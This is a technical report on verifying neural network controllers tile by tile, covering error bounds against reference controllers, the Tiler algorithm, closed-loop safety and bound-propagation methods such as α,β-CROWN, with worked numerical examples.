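# Verifying a neural network controller tile by tile: from error bounds on regions of the state space to guarantees for the controlled system

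## Learned controllers, tiles and what a proof can claim

A neural network controller is a trained function that turns measurements of a physical system, called the plant, into an action such as a steering angle or a turn rate. The plant's state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes it at a given moment. Verifying the controller means proving mathematically that its outputs, or the motions they cause, stay within stated limits. One family of methods divides the state space into small regions, usually boxes, and proves a statement about every state in each one. These regions are called tiles, or cells in many papers, and the part of the state space they cover is the operating region.

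Controller and plant form a loop. A sensor turns the current state into an observation, which may be a few measured numbers or a camera image. The network turns the observation into an action, the plant moves to a new state under that action, and the cycle starts again, usually at a fixed rate. Write x for the state, π for the controller, f for the equations of the plant and x⁺ for the state one step later. If the network reads the state directly, one turn of the loop is

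x⁺ = f(x, π(x)).

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call the function on the right the closed-loop map. Safety over time depends on how this map behaves when applied repeatedly to its own output.

### Why designers use a network

Much of the literature still uses an example from aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu began as a table. Its designers used dynamic programming, which scores each action by its expected long-run outcome, to rate five turn advisories at every point of a grid over seven state variables, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*,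 started from a version 180 times smaller, which still had 120 million grid points and took up more than 2 GB. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit older certified avionics. Their network took up 2.4 MB, and in simulation it outperformed the table on most of their measures because a continuous function smooths over the jumps between grid points.

Another reason to use a neural network is that optimisation can be slow. At every control step, model predictive control chooses an action by solving a new optimisation problem over the next stretch of motion. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the burden this puts on embedded hardware, and lists among the advantages of a network that it takes a fixed amount of computation to evaluate. For the small balancing robot in *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), the solver needs several hundred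 milliseconds on a desktop processor, while a network of four layers with 100 neurons each, trained on 3.5 million solved examples, runs on the robot itself in under 300 microseconds. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the exact controller consistently took longer than the tool's one-millisecond control cycle, while the network ran within it.

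Controllers that take camera images as input are a different case, because no one can tabulate an action for every possible image. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) notes that deep networks can handle high-dimensional inputs such as images, including in designs that map raw sensor data directly to an action. A proof about such a controller also needs a model of the camera. Some researchers use an image surrogate, which is a generator network trained to produce images from states.

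When a network replaces a table or a solver, the original can serve as a reference controller, a trusted rule that defines the correct action. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, identifies the worst-case approximation error against the predictive controller as the quantity to verify. An error bound is a proven upper limit on that error over a tile, and it is much stronger than average agreement. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built VerticalCAS, an open-source system of climb and descend advisories modelled on an early ACAS X design, and used neural networks to compress its table from 1.22 GB to 103 KB. The networks gave the table's advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show where the other 5.1 per cent of cases lie or whether an aircraft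 in trouble would meet them.

### Testing and proof

Each simulation follows one starting state, so any number of simulations covers only finitely many states and can miss unsafe ones. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched the 45 ACAS Xu networks for near mid-air collisions by working backwards from the unsafe states, and usually found one in less than a minute. For comparison, they also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with a hundred batches for each of two kinds of flight. A batch produced an average of 17.07 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in 21 million runs, when the vertical gap between them was closing. A single batch of the second kind would most likely have found no collisions.

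The random runs also gave a misleading picture of where collisions can occur. In level flight, no simulated collision involved an own aircraft faster than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 881.6. Directed search for an input on which the system violates its specification is called falsification, and it improves on random sampling. But as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, falsification finds bugs and gives no guarantee. A search can fail to find a violation even when one exists.

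A verifier takes a whole tile as input and computes limits on the network's output that hold at every state in the tile, rather than running the network at chosen points. Julian and Kochenderfer covered the operating region of VerticalCAS with 653,600 tiles, using smaller tiles where the two aircraft are close in altitude. For each tile, they used the verifier ReluVal to check whether each of the nine networks could issue each of the nine advisories anywhere in the tile. The 52.5 million queries took 5.54 hours of processor time. HorizontalCAS, the turning version, required 74.1 million tiles and 227 hours, so full coverage can take a lot of computation even with three inputs per network.

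### Correct outputs and safe motion

An open-loop claim is about the network alone, namely that its output is correct, or within a stated distance of correct, at every state in a given tile. A closed-loop claim is that the controller and plant, running together, never enter an unsafe region from any starting state in a given set. Proving an open-loop claim does not by itself prove a closed-loop one.

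A well-known open-loop property of ACAS Xu requires a turn command whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "sanity checks". These properties don't account for how the aircraft responds to the turn command, or for the system running again a second later, when it may change its advice.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that a state can be safe in itself and yet have no action that keeps the system safe, as when a car nears an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a crash. If a tile contains only such states and the specification demands full braking, a network can satisfy the specification with zero error at every state in the tile, and the car will still crash. No check of that tile could have prevented the crash, because the harmful action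 came earlier, in the tile where the car picked up too much speed.

An error bound on a tile limits the error in a single action, but the effect of that error after a hundred actions depends on the plant. A slightly wrong action moves the plant to a slightly different state, the network then responds to that state, and the deviation may shrink or grow from one step to the next. Everett describes a similar problem in the analysis, where any slack in the bounds on the network compounds over time because outputs feed into later inputs.

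The collisions that Bak and Tran found are closed-loop failures of this kind, and they occurred even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In one, the own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the network commanded a turn that carried it back into the intruder's path. In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the bearing angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. Bak and Tran searched for collisions without first proving a list of open-loop properties for these networks, so the braking car remains the example showing that a network can satisfy such properties and still fail in closed loop. The aircraft collisions show that closed-loop failures occur in one of the most studied benchmarks in the field.

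An open-loop proof can sometimes carry over to the closed loop. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a control envelope, a rule that specifies the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule keeps the plant safe forever. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only when distance and speed leave enough room. The proof also supplies an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The remaining step is to check that the network picks a permitted action at every state in that set, which is an open-loop question because the envelope already accounts for the physics.

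Closed-loop claims also differ in how much time they cover. Teuber and colleagues remark that a guarantee for a few seconds is of little use for cruise control, since safety must not depend on the length of the trip. Tools that push sets of states through the loop can sometimes give guarantees for unlimited time. In the VerticalCAS analysis, the set of reachable tiles eventually stopped changing and contained no collision, so the guarantee covers all later time as well. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, describes such tools as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because approximation errors build up from step to step, which is too strong as a general rule.

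### Proved, refuted, inconclusive

Computing the exact range of a network's output over a tile is often too slow for networks of useful size. Verifiers therefore use an over-approximation, a set that contains every true behaviour and may also contain impossible ones. In VerticalCAS, if ReluVal found that two advisories could each occur somewhere in a tile, the analysis allowed both everywhere in that tile. If no behaviour in this larger set reaches the unsafe region, the real system doesn't reach it either.

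Loose bounds can leave a true claim unproved, even for an expression as simple as x − x². Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.5 on the tile 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives x ≤ 1 and x² ≥ 0, hence x − x² ≤ 1. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, although the real maximum is only 0.25. Splitting the tile into three pieces tightens the bound. The same method gives at most 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 on 0 to 0.5, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on 0.5 to 0.75, and 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375 on 0.75 to 1, which proves the claim for the whole tile.

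A verification method is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe case, provided its assumptions hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains how the standard tools for networks combine the two properties. Linear bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower limits through the layers, is sound, but its limits may be too loose to settle a property. Branch and bound recovers completeness by splitting an unsettled problem into smaller ones and bounding each again, as in the calculation above. This works for a network in isolation, but there is no such general remedy for the closed loop. Kresse and colleagues note that computing exactly which states a system can reach is undecidable when the system mixes continuous motion and discrete switching in a general enough way.

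A sound check of a tile ends in one of three verdicts, which this report calls proved, refuted and inconclusive. They correspond to "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" in the α,β-CROWN verifier, which Li and colleagues use in their tutorial. A refutation needs a concrete state at which the real system violates the claim. Bak and Tran's method analyses a version of the system with rounded states, so they replayed the starting state of each suspected collision on the original networks before counting it.

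An inconclusive tile has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it is not evidence of danger. Julian and Kochenderfer got an inconclusive result when they allowed the pilot to deviate further from the advised acceleration. With a tolerance of 5 feet per second squared, the analysis guaranteed 101 feet of vertical separation when the aircraft lose horizontal separation, just above the limit of 100. With a tolerance of 6, it guaranteed only 12 feet, and the proof failed. They did not conclude that the system had become unsafe, because the over-approximation alone could have produced the apparent collision. The analysis cannot determine whether any pilot response within the wider tolerance would actually lead to a collision.

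### A system small enough for hand calculation

A plant with a single state variable is enough to follow the arithmetic from start to finish. Let

x⁺ = x + 0.1u, with reference controller u = −2x and operating region |x| ≤ 1.

The state x can be read as a vehicle's distance from a centre line in metres, u as its sideways velocity in metres per second, and 0.1 as the time step in seconds. At x = 0.5 the reference controller gives u = −1, and the plant moves to x⁺ = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A network trained to copy this controller would return a number near −1 at the same state. Simulating this step covers only x = 0.5, whereas a check of the tile from 0.4 to 0.6 has to cover every state in the tile, including x = 0.5001.

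A tile-by-tile argument first defines, for each tile, which outputs count as correct anywhere inside it. The Tiler algorithm builds on this step. A verifier then bounds the network's outputs over the tile, and comparing these bounds with the correct outputs gives an error bound. The error bound applies only to a single instant, so the results for separate tiles have to be combined with the equations of the plant. One way is to work out which tiles can follow which. Another is to use a tool that computes the reachable set, all the states the loop can be in at a given time. The guarantee must be stated with all its assumptions, including the plant equations, the accuracy of the sensors and the arithmetic of the hardware, and it holds only for motions that stay inside the operating region.

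## Defining the correct output for every state in a tile

A verifier can bound a network's outputs over a tile without a specification of which outputs are correct at each state. To check whether the network is correct, it needs that specification from the designer. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) contrast this check with the more common proof of robustness, which shows only that a network's output is stable in small neighbourhoods around selected inputs, even though the output there may be wrong.

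A specification can require the output to be close to a ground truth, close to the action of a reference controller, or inside a set of safe actions.

### Closeness to a ground truth

Some networks in a control loop only estimate a quantity, such as a vehicle's distance from the centre line, and a conventional controller then chooses the action. The correct output is the quantity's true value, the ground truth. When the input is an image, it is hard to write constraints on the input that specify which images a correctness claim covers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe this difficulty in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* and try to learn a description of the relevant property instead. Yang and Rinard start from the state, because the ground truth is usually easy to compute from it, and use a model of the camera to determine which images the state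 can produce.

The camera model must be accurate enough to bound the value of every pixel. For a camera that looks at a known flat target, *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the model from coordinate transformations instead of training data. This gives a firm bound on the error in the camera's estimated position and orientation, provided that the pixel noise stays within a stated limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead measures the perception error. For each region of the state space, it records the largest error along every sample trajectory that visits the region. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses these records to bound the error for new trajectories of the same kind. This bound holds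 with a stated probability, so it is weaker than one that holds at every state.

A proof of this kind bounds the estimation error but doesn't cover the action the controller takes based on the estimate. An error of 10 centimetres may be harmless in the middle of a lane but dangerous at its edge.

### Closeness to a reference controller

A network that reads the state directly needs no camera model, because its inputs have a physical meaning. The designer needs a reference controller whose output can be computed, or at least bounded, over a whole tile.

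Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, show what a bound on the distance to such a reference can deliver. Their plant is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, and the reference λ(x) is a model predictive controller. If d(x) = π(x) − λ(x) is the network's error, the closed loop becomes

x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x) = Ax + Bλ(x) + Bd(x),

which is the reference loop with a disturbance added. They prove that if the largest error over the operating region stays below a threshold, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target and respects its constraints on the way. To get convergence to the target itself, they also limit how fast the error can change from state to state near the target. They compute both quantities exactly by mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises over linear constraints combined with yes-or-no choices. The computation runs offline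 and treats the whole region at once, without tiles. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) applies the same kind of exact computation to polytopic plants, whose linear equations may vary within a known range.

When a reference controller defines the correct output, any mistake it makes also counts as correct. Fabiani and Goulart assume that their reference stabilises the plant. Matching the reference can also be a stricter requirement than safety. If the reference brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the network brakes at 4, the network has an error of 1 even where both actions are safe. Fabiani and Goulart note that a network that fails their conditions may still behave well in practice.

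Using one error limit for the whole region makes the requirement even stricter. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces it with a limit that varies with the state, and shows that a smaller network can then meet the specification when the target set is small. A tile-by-tile check gives a state-dependent bound automatically, since each tile has its own error bound.

### Membership in a set of safe actions

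The control envelope that Teuber and colleagues use for a car following another is a specification of this type. Any action it permits is correct, so the network doesn't have to resemble a particular controller. Over a tile, the requirement becomes a limit on the network's output, which standard verifiers can already check. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of checking that a small network's output stays below 15 whenever the first input is between 4 and 6 and the second is between 1 and 5.

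The set of safe outputs can change within a tile. Suppose a car can safely accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared at one edge of a tile but only at up to 1 at the other. A simple check must then limit acceleration to 1 throughout the tile. This limit is sound but stricter than necessary for most of the states, and smaller tiles reduce the excess strictness.

Deriving the safe actions is the hard part, because it requires the equations of the plant and, for lasting safety, an argument like the one behind the control envelope. A rule that an engineer merely finds sensible, such as a sanity check for ACAS Xu, has the same form but does not guarantee safety. A network that chooses only safe actions can still perform badly. For example, a network that always applies full braking satisfies the car's envelope, but the car never reaches its destination.

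### The Tiler algorithm

Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, works with a ground truth, but its arithmetic applies equally to a reference controller. Let x be the state, λ(x) the correct output, and g(x) the set of inputs that the sensor can produce in that state. They call g the observation process. It returns a set because noise can turn one state into many different inputs. For each input z, the network returns π(z). The algorithm has five steps:

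1. Divide the operating region into tiles that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, compute an interval [l, u] that contains λ(x) for every state x in the tile.
3. Compute a box that contains every input the states in the tile can produce. For images, the box consists of a lower and an upper limit for each pixel.
4. Use a solver to find an interval [l′, u′] that contains the network's output for every input in the box.
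5. Compute the error bound e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The error bound for a tile is the larger of two distances, one between the highest possible output and the lowest possible correct value, and the other between the lowest possible output and the highest possible correct value. If the bound is no greater than the error the designer can tolerate, the tile is verified.

The global bound is the largest e over all tiles. Tiler also gives a local bound for any input, which is the largest e among the tiles whose boxes contain that input. It uses the largest because boxes can overlap, and the input alone isn't enough to determine which of those tiles the state is in. If several states can produce the same image, Yang and Rinard count the true value at each of them as a possible correct answer and measure the error against the one farthest from the network's output.

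The bounds are sound under four conditions:

- The tiles account for every input that the sensor can produce in the operating region.
- For every such input and each of its possible correct values, some tile can produce the input and has that value in its interval [l, u].
- Each box contains all the inputs that its tile can produce.
- Each interval [l′, u′] contains the network's output for every input in the box.

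To prove the bounds, let z be any input and y any correct value for it. By the conditions on coverage and correct values, some tile can produce z and has l ≤ y ≤ u. The tile's box contains z, so l′ ≤ π(z) ≤ u′. Then π(z) − y is at most u′ − l, and y − π(z) is at most u − l′, so the error can't exceed e for that tile. It therefore can't exceed the local or the global bound.

If the controller reads the state exactly, g(x) = x and the box is the tile itself, so the designer has to get only the coverage and the two intervals right.

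### One tile by hand, and the floor under the bound

Take the scalar plant from the previous section, with reference controller u = −2x, and consider the tile 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6. The reference output runs from −1.2 to −1.0. Suppose a verifier has bounded the network's output on this tile between −1.25 and −0.9. Then

e = max(−0.9 − (−1.2), −1.0 − (−1.25)) = max(0.3, 0.25) = 0.3.

Two different networks fit these numbers. If the network computes 3.5x − 3 on this tile, its output rises from −1.25 to −0.9 while the reference falls, and the error at x = 0.6 is 0.3. If it computes −3.5x + 0.85, its output falls from −0.9 to −1.25, and the error is 0.1 at x = 0.5, 0.05 at x = 0.6, and at most 0.1 in between. The formula gives 0.3 in both cases because the two intervals don't show which output belongs to which state.

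Even a perfect network, whose true error is zero everywhere, gets a positive bound. Its output interval equals the reference interval, [−1.2, −1.0], so e = −1.0 − (−1.2) = 0.2. A perfect network's bound is therefore at least u − l, the width of the reference interval. If the output interval is exact for the tile, the bound exceeds the largest true error by at most this width. The network then outputs u′ at some state in the tile, where the correct value is at most u, so the true error there is at least u′ − u, which is u − l less than u′ − l. The same reasoning applies to the other distance. Halving the tile to 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.55 halves the width to 0.1.

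A verifier can remove the floor by bounding the difference π(x) − λ(x) directly. For a perfect copy of the reference, the difference is zero at every state, and the bound can be zero too. In the scalar example, a verifier that keeps the network's output as a linear function of x can subtract −2x before evaluating the result over the tile. For −3.5x + 0.85, this gives −1.5x + 0.85, which lies between −0.05 and 0.1 on the tile.

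Paulsen and colleagues built ReluDiff to bound the difference between the outputs of two networks with the same structure, such as an original and its compressed copy. They give the example of the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting their separately computed output intervals gives a difference of up to 4.1 in either direction, but the true difference, 0.1x, is at most 0.1 in either direction. ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounds their difference layer by layer. Given two identical networks, it proved in less than a second that their outputs agree to within an arbitrarily small tolerance. On the same test, ReluVal timed out after several hours, and the verifier DeepPoly could not prove agreement. Of the 842 properties tested, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

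Pairing neurons doesn't work for a reference that is a table or an optimisation solver. Fabiani and Goulart handle one important class of solvers, predictive controllers with a linear plant and a quadratic cost. Such a controller is piecewise linear, and so is a network of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Both therefore fit into one optimisation problem whose objective is the difference between their outputs. Tiler can't do this for images, because a box of pixel limits doesn't preserve which image came from which state.

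### The road-camera study

Yang and Rinard tested Tiler on an idealised road with a centre line and two side lines. The state has two variables, the camera's sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units and the angle from −60 to 60 degrees. A unit is roughly 5 centimetres, and each side line is 50 units from the centre line. The network estimates both variables from a 32×32-pixel greyscale image. It has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and they trained it on 130,000 generated images from a slightly wider range of positions.

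The camera model sends a ray from each pixel through the focal point and assigns the pixel the brightness of whatever the ray hits. As the camera moves within a tile, the point where the ray meets the road sweeps over a small patch. The darkest and brightest points in the patch set the lower and upper limits on that pixel's brightness.

With tiles of side 0.1 in both variables, the operating region contains 960,000 tiles. Each tile requires solving four optimisation problems, a minimum and a maximum for each of the two outputs. Solving all 3.84 million problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or just over half a second of processor time per problem.

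| Quantity | Offset (units) | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Global error bound | 12.66 | 7.13 |
| Largest error observed by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08 |
| Bound that holds on 99 per cent of the state space | 2.65 | 3.69 |

The offset bound of 12.66 units is about 63 centimetres, or 15.8 per cent of the measurement range, which is a poor guarantee for a vehicle in a lane. Most of it comes from the network's actual error. Sampling each tile on a grid with spacing 0.05 found an error of 9.12 units, so no verifier could have proved a bound below that. The bound is at most 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres, on 99 per cent of the state space. Unlike a single global bound, a map of the tile bounds shows this difference and where the network needs more training.

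On 99 per cent of the state space, the bound exceeded the largest sampled error in the same tile by less than 1.41 units. Variation in the correct offset explains very little of this gap, because the offset varies by only 0.1 within a tile. The rest has to come from the boxes, which include combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, and from the sampling, which can miss the worst state in a tile.

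An earlier version of *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* reports the road study with the same network, tiles and error bounds. The later version adds adaptive tiling, a study with a laser sensor and a detector for inputs outside the specification.

### The effect of tile size

Yang and Rinard repeated the road study with tiles of side 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Smaller tiles always gave tighter bounds, but the solving time was lowest at 0.2 and rose in both directions. Solving takes longer with smaller tiles because there are more problems to solve, and with larger tiles because each problem is harder. More neurons can be either on or off within a larger tile, and the solver has to consider both cases.

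Adaptive tiling varies the tile size across the region. Tiler starts with tiles of side 0.2 and checks them against the required error bounds, here 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees. If a tile fails or takes the solver more than five seconds, Tiler splits it into four, down to a minimum side of 0.05. This proved the bounds over 99.7 per cent of the state space in 9.05 hours. Fixed tiles of side 0.05 needed 45.5 hours for the same coverage, and fixed tiles of side 0.2 covered only 85.2 per cent. Adaptive tiling was faster than the small fixed tiles because more than 80 per cent of the space needed no splitting.

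The laser study applies the method to a network that classifies a road sign as a square, a triangle or a circle. With discrete outputs, each tile must have a single correct answer, and the network is either proved correct on it or not. Every tile has a single answer here because the shape is part of the state, but in a collision-avoidance table the correct advisory can change in the middle of a tile. The sensor noise is Gaussian, which has no upper limit, so Yang and Rinard widened each box by five standard deviations. A reading then falls inside its box with probability above 0.999, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. With 5,400 tiles per shape, they proved the network correct on 96.9 per cent of the state space. Adaptive tiling raised this to 98.6 per cent in 7,563 seconds, about a fifth of the time a uniformly finer grid took.

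They also looked at misclassified inputs from some of the tiles that failed. Some of these inputs looked nothing like the sign and appeared only because the box was too large. Others resembled the sign, which suggests a real weakness in the network. Under the strict definition of a refutation, both kinds of tile stay inconclusive until someone finds a state that produces the misclassified input.

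### Inputs outside the specification

Tiler's guarantee covers only inputs that the observation process can produce. If the camera sees a different road, the network still returns an estimate, but without a guarantee. When Yang and Rinard wrote the earlier version, they knew of no tractable way to decide whether a given image could come from the modelled road. The later version substitutes a check against the stored boxes, and flags an input as illegal if no box contains it.

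Searching all the boxes took 1.04 seconds per image. For a legal image, the true state must lie within the global error bound of the network's estimate, so the search can be limited to the tiles in that range, which took 0.04 seconds. In Yang and Rinard's tests, the detector correctly classified all 500 images of each of three kinds: legal images, legal images with random noise on every pixel, and images of a wider road with a double centre line. They report the same perfect score in a set of slides, with 1,000 images of each kind.

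These were easy cases because the upper half of every image in the modelled scene is sky of constant brightness, so almost any noise there puts an image outside every box. For the same reason, the detector would reject nearly every image from a real camera unless the observation process included realistic noise. Including that noise would enlarge the boxes and loosen the error bounds. The detector can also accept an image that no camera position produces, if the image falls inside a box. The network's output for such an image still lies within the interval [l′, u′] for that box, so it can't be far from the output for a legal image in the same box. But the image has no true state, so there is no correct output to measure the error against.

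## Bounding the network's output over one tile

The error bound on a tile can only be as tight as the interval [l′, u′] that a verifier proves for the network's output. Interval arithmetic needs the least computation but gives the loosest interval. Linear bound propagation needs more computation and gives tighter limits. Exact encodings find the true range, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

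A network with two neurons is enough to compare them. Write relu(z) = max(0, z) for the output of a ReLU neuron with input z, and let

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x).

On the tile −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1].

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit on the result of each operation in the network. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so the method applies the ReLU to both limits.

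On this tile, relu(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2 and relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This interval is sound but three times as wide as the true range. Its lower end comes from combining relu(x + 1) = 0, which happens only at x = −1, with relu(x) = 1, which happens only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same x.

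Splitting the tile at 0 removes the error in the lower bound but not in the upper bound. For −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first lies between 0 and 1, which gives the exact range [0, 1]. For 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the first neuron lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives [0, 2] although f equals 1 throughout. The two halves together therefore give [0, 2]. Further splits reduce the error in the upper bound slowly. A piece of the right half with width w gives [1 − w, 1 + w], so proving f ≤ 1.1 takes ten pieces there, and no finite number is enough to prove f ≤ 1.

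### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the state x instead of fixed numbers, so the bounds reflect how the neuron depends on x. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a and b on the tile. If a ≥ 0, the neuron is on everywhere in the tile and relu(z) = z. If b ≤ 0, it is off everywhere and relu(z) = 0. If a < 0 < b, the neuron is undecided, and the limits are

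αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper limit is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower limit is a line through the origin.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative on the tile, so relu(x + 1) = x + 1 exactly. The other neuron is undecided, with a = −1 and b = 1, so αx ≤ relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Because f subtracts this neuron, the neuron's upper line gives the lower limit of f, and its lower line gives the upper limit:

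(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is smallest at x = −1, where it is 0. The right side is largest at x = 1, where it is 2 − α. A slope of α = 0 therefore gives the range [0, 2], and a slope of α = 1 gives the true range, [0, 1], without any split.

The best slope depends on the function. For −relu(x) on the same tile, the upper limit is −αx, which reaches α at x = −1, so slope 0 is best. The first α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the bound still holds if the optimisation stops early, though it may be loose.

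In a network with many layers, the calculation runs backwards from the output, as Li and colleagues explain. To find a lower limit, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed those neurons and repeats the step for the layer before, until only the state remains:

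F(x) ≥ c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + d.

The smallest value of the right side over a box lies at a corner. The verifier finds it by setting xᵢ to its lower limit where cᵢ is positive and to its upper limit where cᵢ is negative. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The verifier must first compute a and b for each neuron, which it can do by treating that neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it.

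Other functions need their own upper and lower linear bounds. Where a sine curve bends downwards, the chord between two points of the curve lies below it and a tangent lies above it. If x and y have lower limits l₁ and l₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) can't be negative, so xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂. These rules let the verifier bound an expression that contains the plant equations as well as the network.

### Exact encodings

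Mixed-integer programming describes an undecided ReLU exactly by adding a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. With y for the neuron's output, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ bδ and y ≤ z − a(1 − δ).

They force y = z if δ = 1 and y = 0 if δ = 0. A solver that maximises f over the tile checks both cases. With δ = 0, x can't be positive, so f = x + 1 is at most 1. With δ = 1, f = (x + 1) − x = 1. The maximum is therefore exactly 1.

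If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the largest y that the constraints allow is b(z − a)/(b − a), the upper line from linear bound propagation. The exact method is more precise because it tries both values of δ for each undecided neuron, which can require up to 2ᵐ combinations for m undecided neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so if all of them were undecided there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, and tighter limits a and b make this easier. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN itself uses a mixed-integer program with limits computed by linear bound propagation.

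Satisfiability solvers treat the on or off state of each neuron as a logical variable. The verifier NeuralSAT, for example, assigns states to some neurons, then checks whether any input in the tile is compatible with them. If none is, it adds a logical clause that rules out the conflicting assignment, so the search doesn't try it again.

No exact method is likely to be fast on every network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark that turns logical formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network violates its property exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every such network would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which no known algorithm does. In practice, according to Li and colleagues,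 mixed-integer and satisfiability solvers also make little use of the parallel hardware of graphics processors.

### Branch and bound

To prove that F(x) > 0 on a tile by branch and bound, the verifier keeps a list of unproved tiles, which at first contains only the original:

1. Take a batch of tiles from the list and compute a lower limit on F over each by linear bound propagation.
2. Drop every tile whose lower limit is above zero, because the claim holds there.
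3. Split each remaining tile in two and put both halves back on the list.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

At every stage, the dropped tiles and the tiles still on the list together cover the original tile. When the list is empty, the dropped tiles therefore cover the whole original tile, and the proof is complete.

In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe for control problems, α,β-CROWN first searches the tile for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds in a single pass. If those bounds don't prove the property, it splits the tile into smaller ones, then bounds each and searches it for counterexamples. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of these smaller tiles at once. If the time limit is reached before α,β-CROWN finds a proof or a counterexample, the original tile stays inconclusive.

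Splitting a tile tightens linear bounds because it narrows the range of each neuron's input and leaves fewer ranges that contain zero. A neuron in the first layer is undecided only on tiles that the boundary z = 0 passes through. With two state variables, this boundary is a straight line, which can cross at most 199 of the 10,000 tiles in a 100 by 100 grid. The neuron's formula is exact on all the others. Boundaries in later layers have kinks, and the computed ranges there are somewhat loose, but these ranges also shrink as the tiles do.

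A neuron that stays undecided also loosens the output bounds less on a small tile. Its upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ab/(b − a). This is at most a quarter of the width b − a, so if the range is one tenth as wide, the largest possible gap is one tenth as large.

#### Choosing where to split

The simplest rule halves the longest side of the tile. Li and colleagues usually prefer to halve the side with the largest |cᵢ| × (width of side i), where cᵢ is the coefficient for direction i in the linear bound from the last pass. This product measures how much the bound changes across the tile in that direction.

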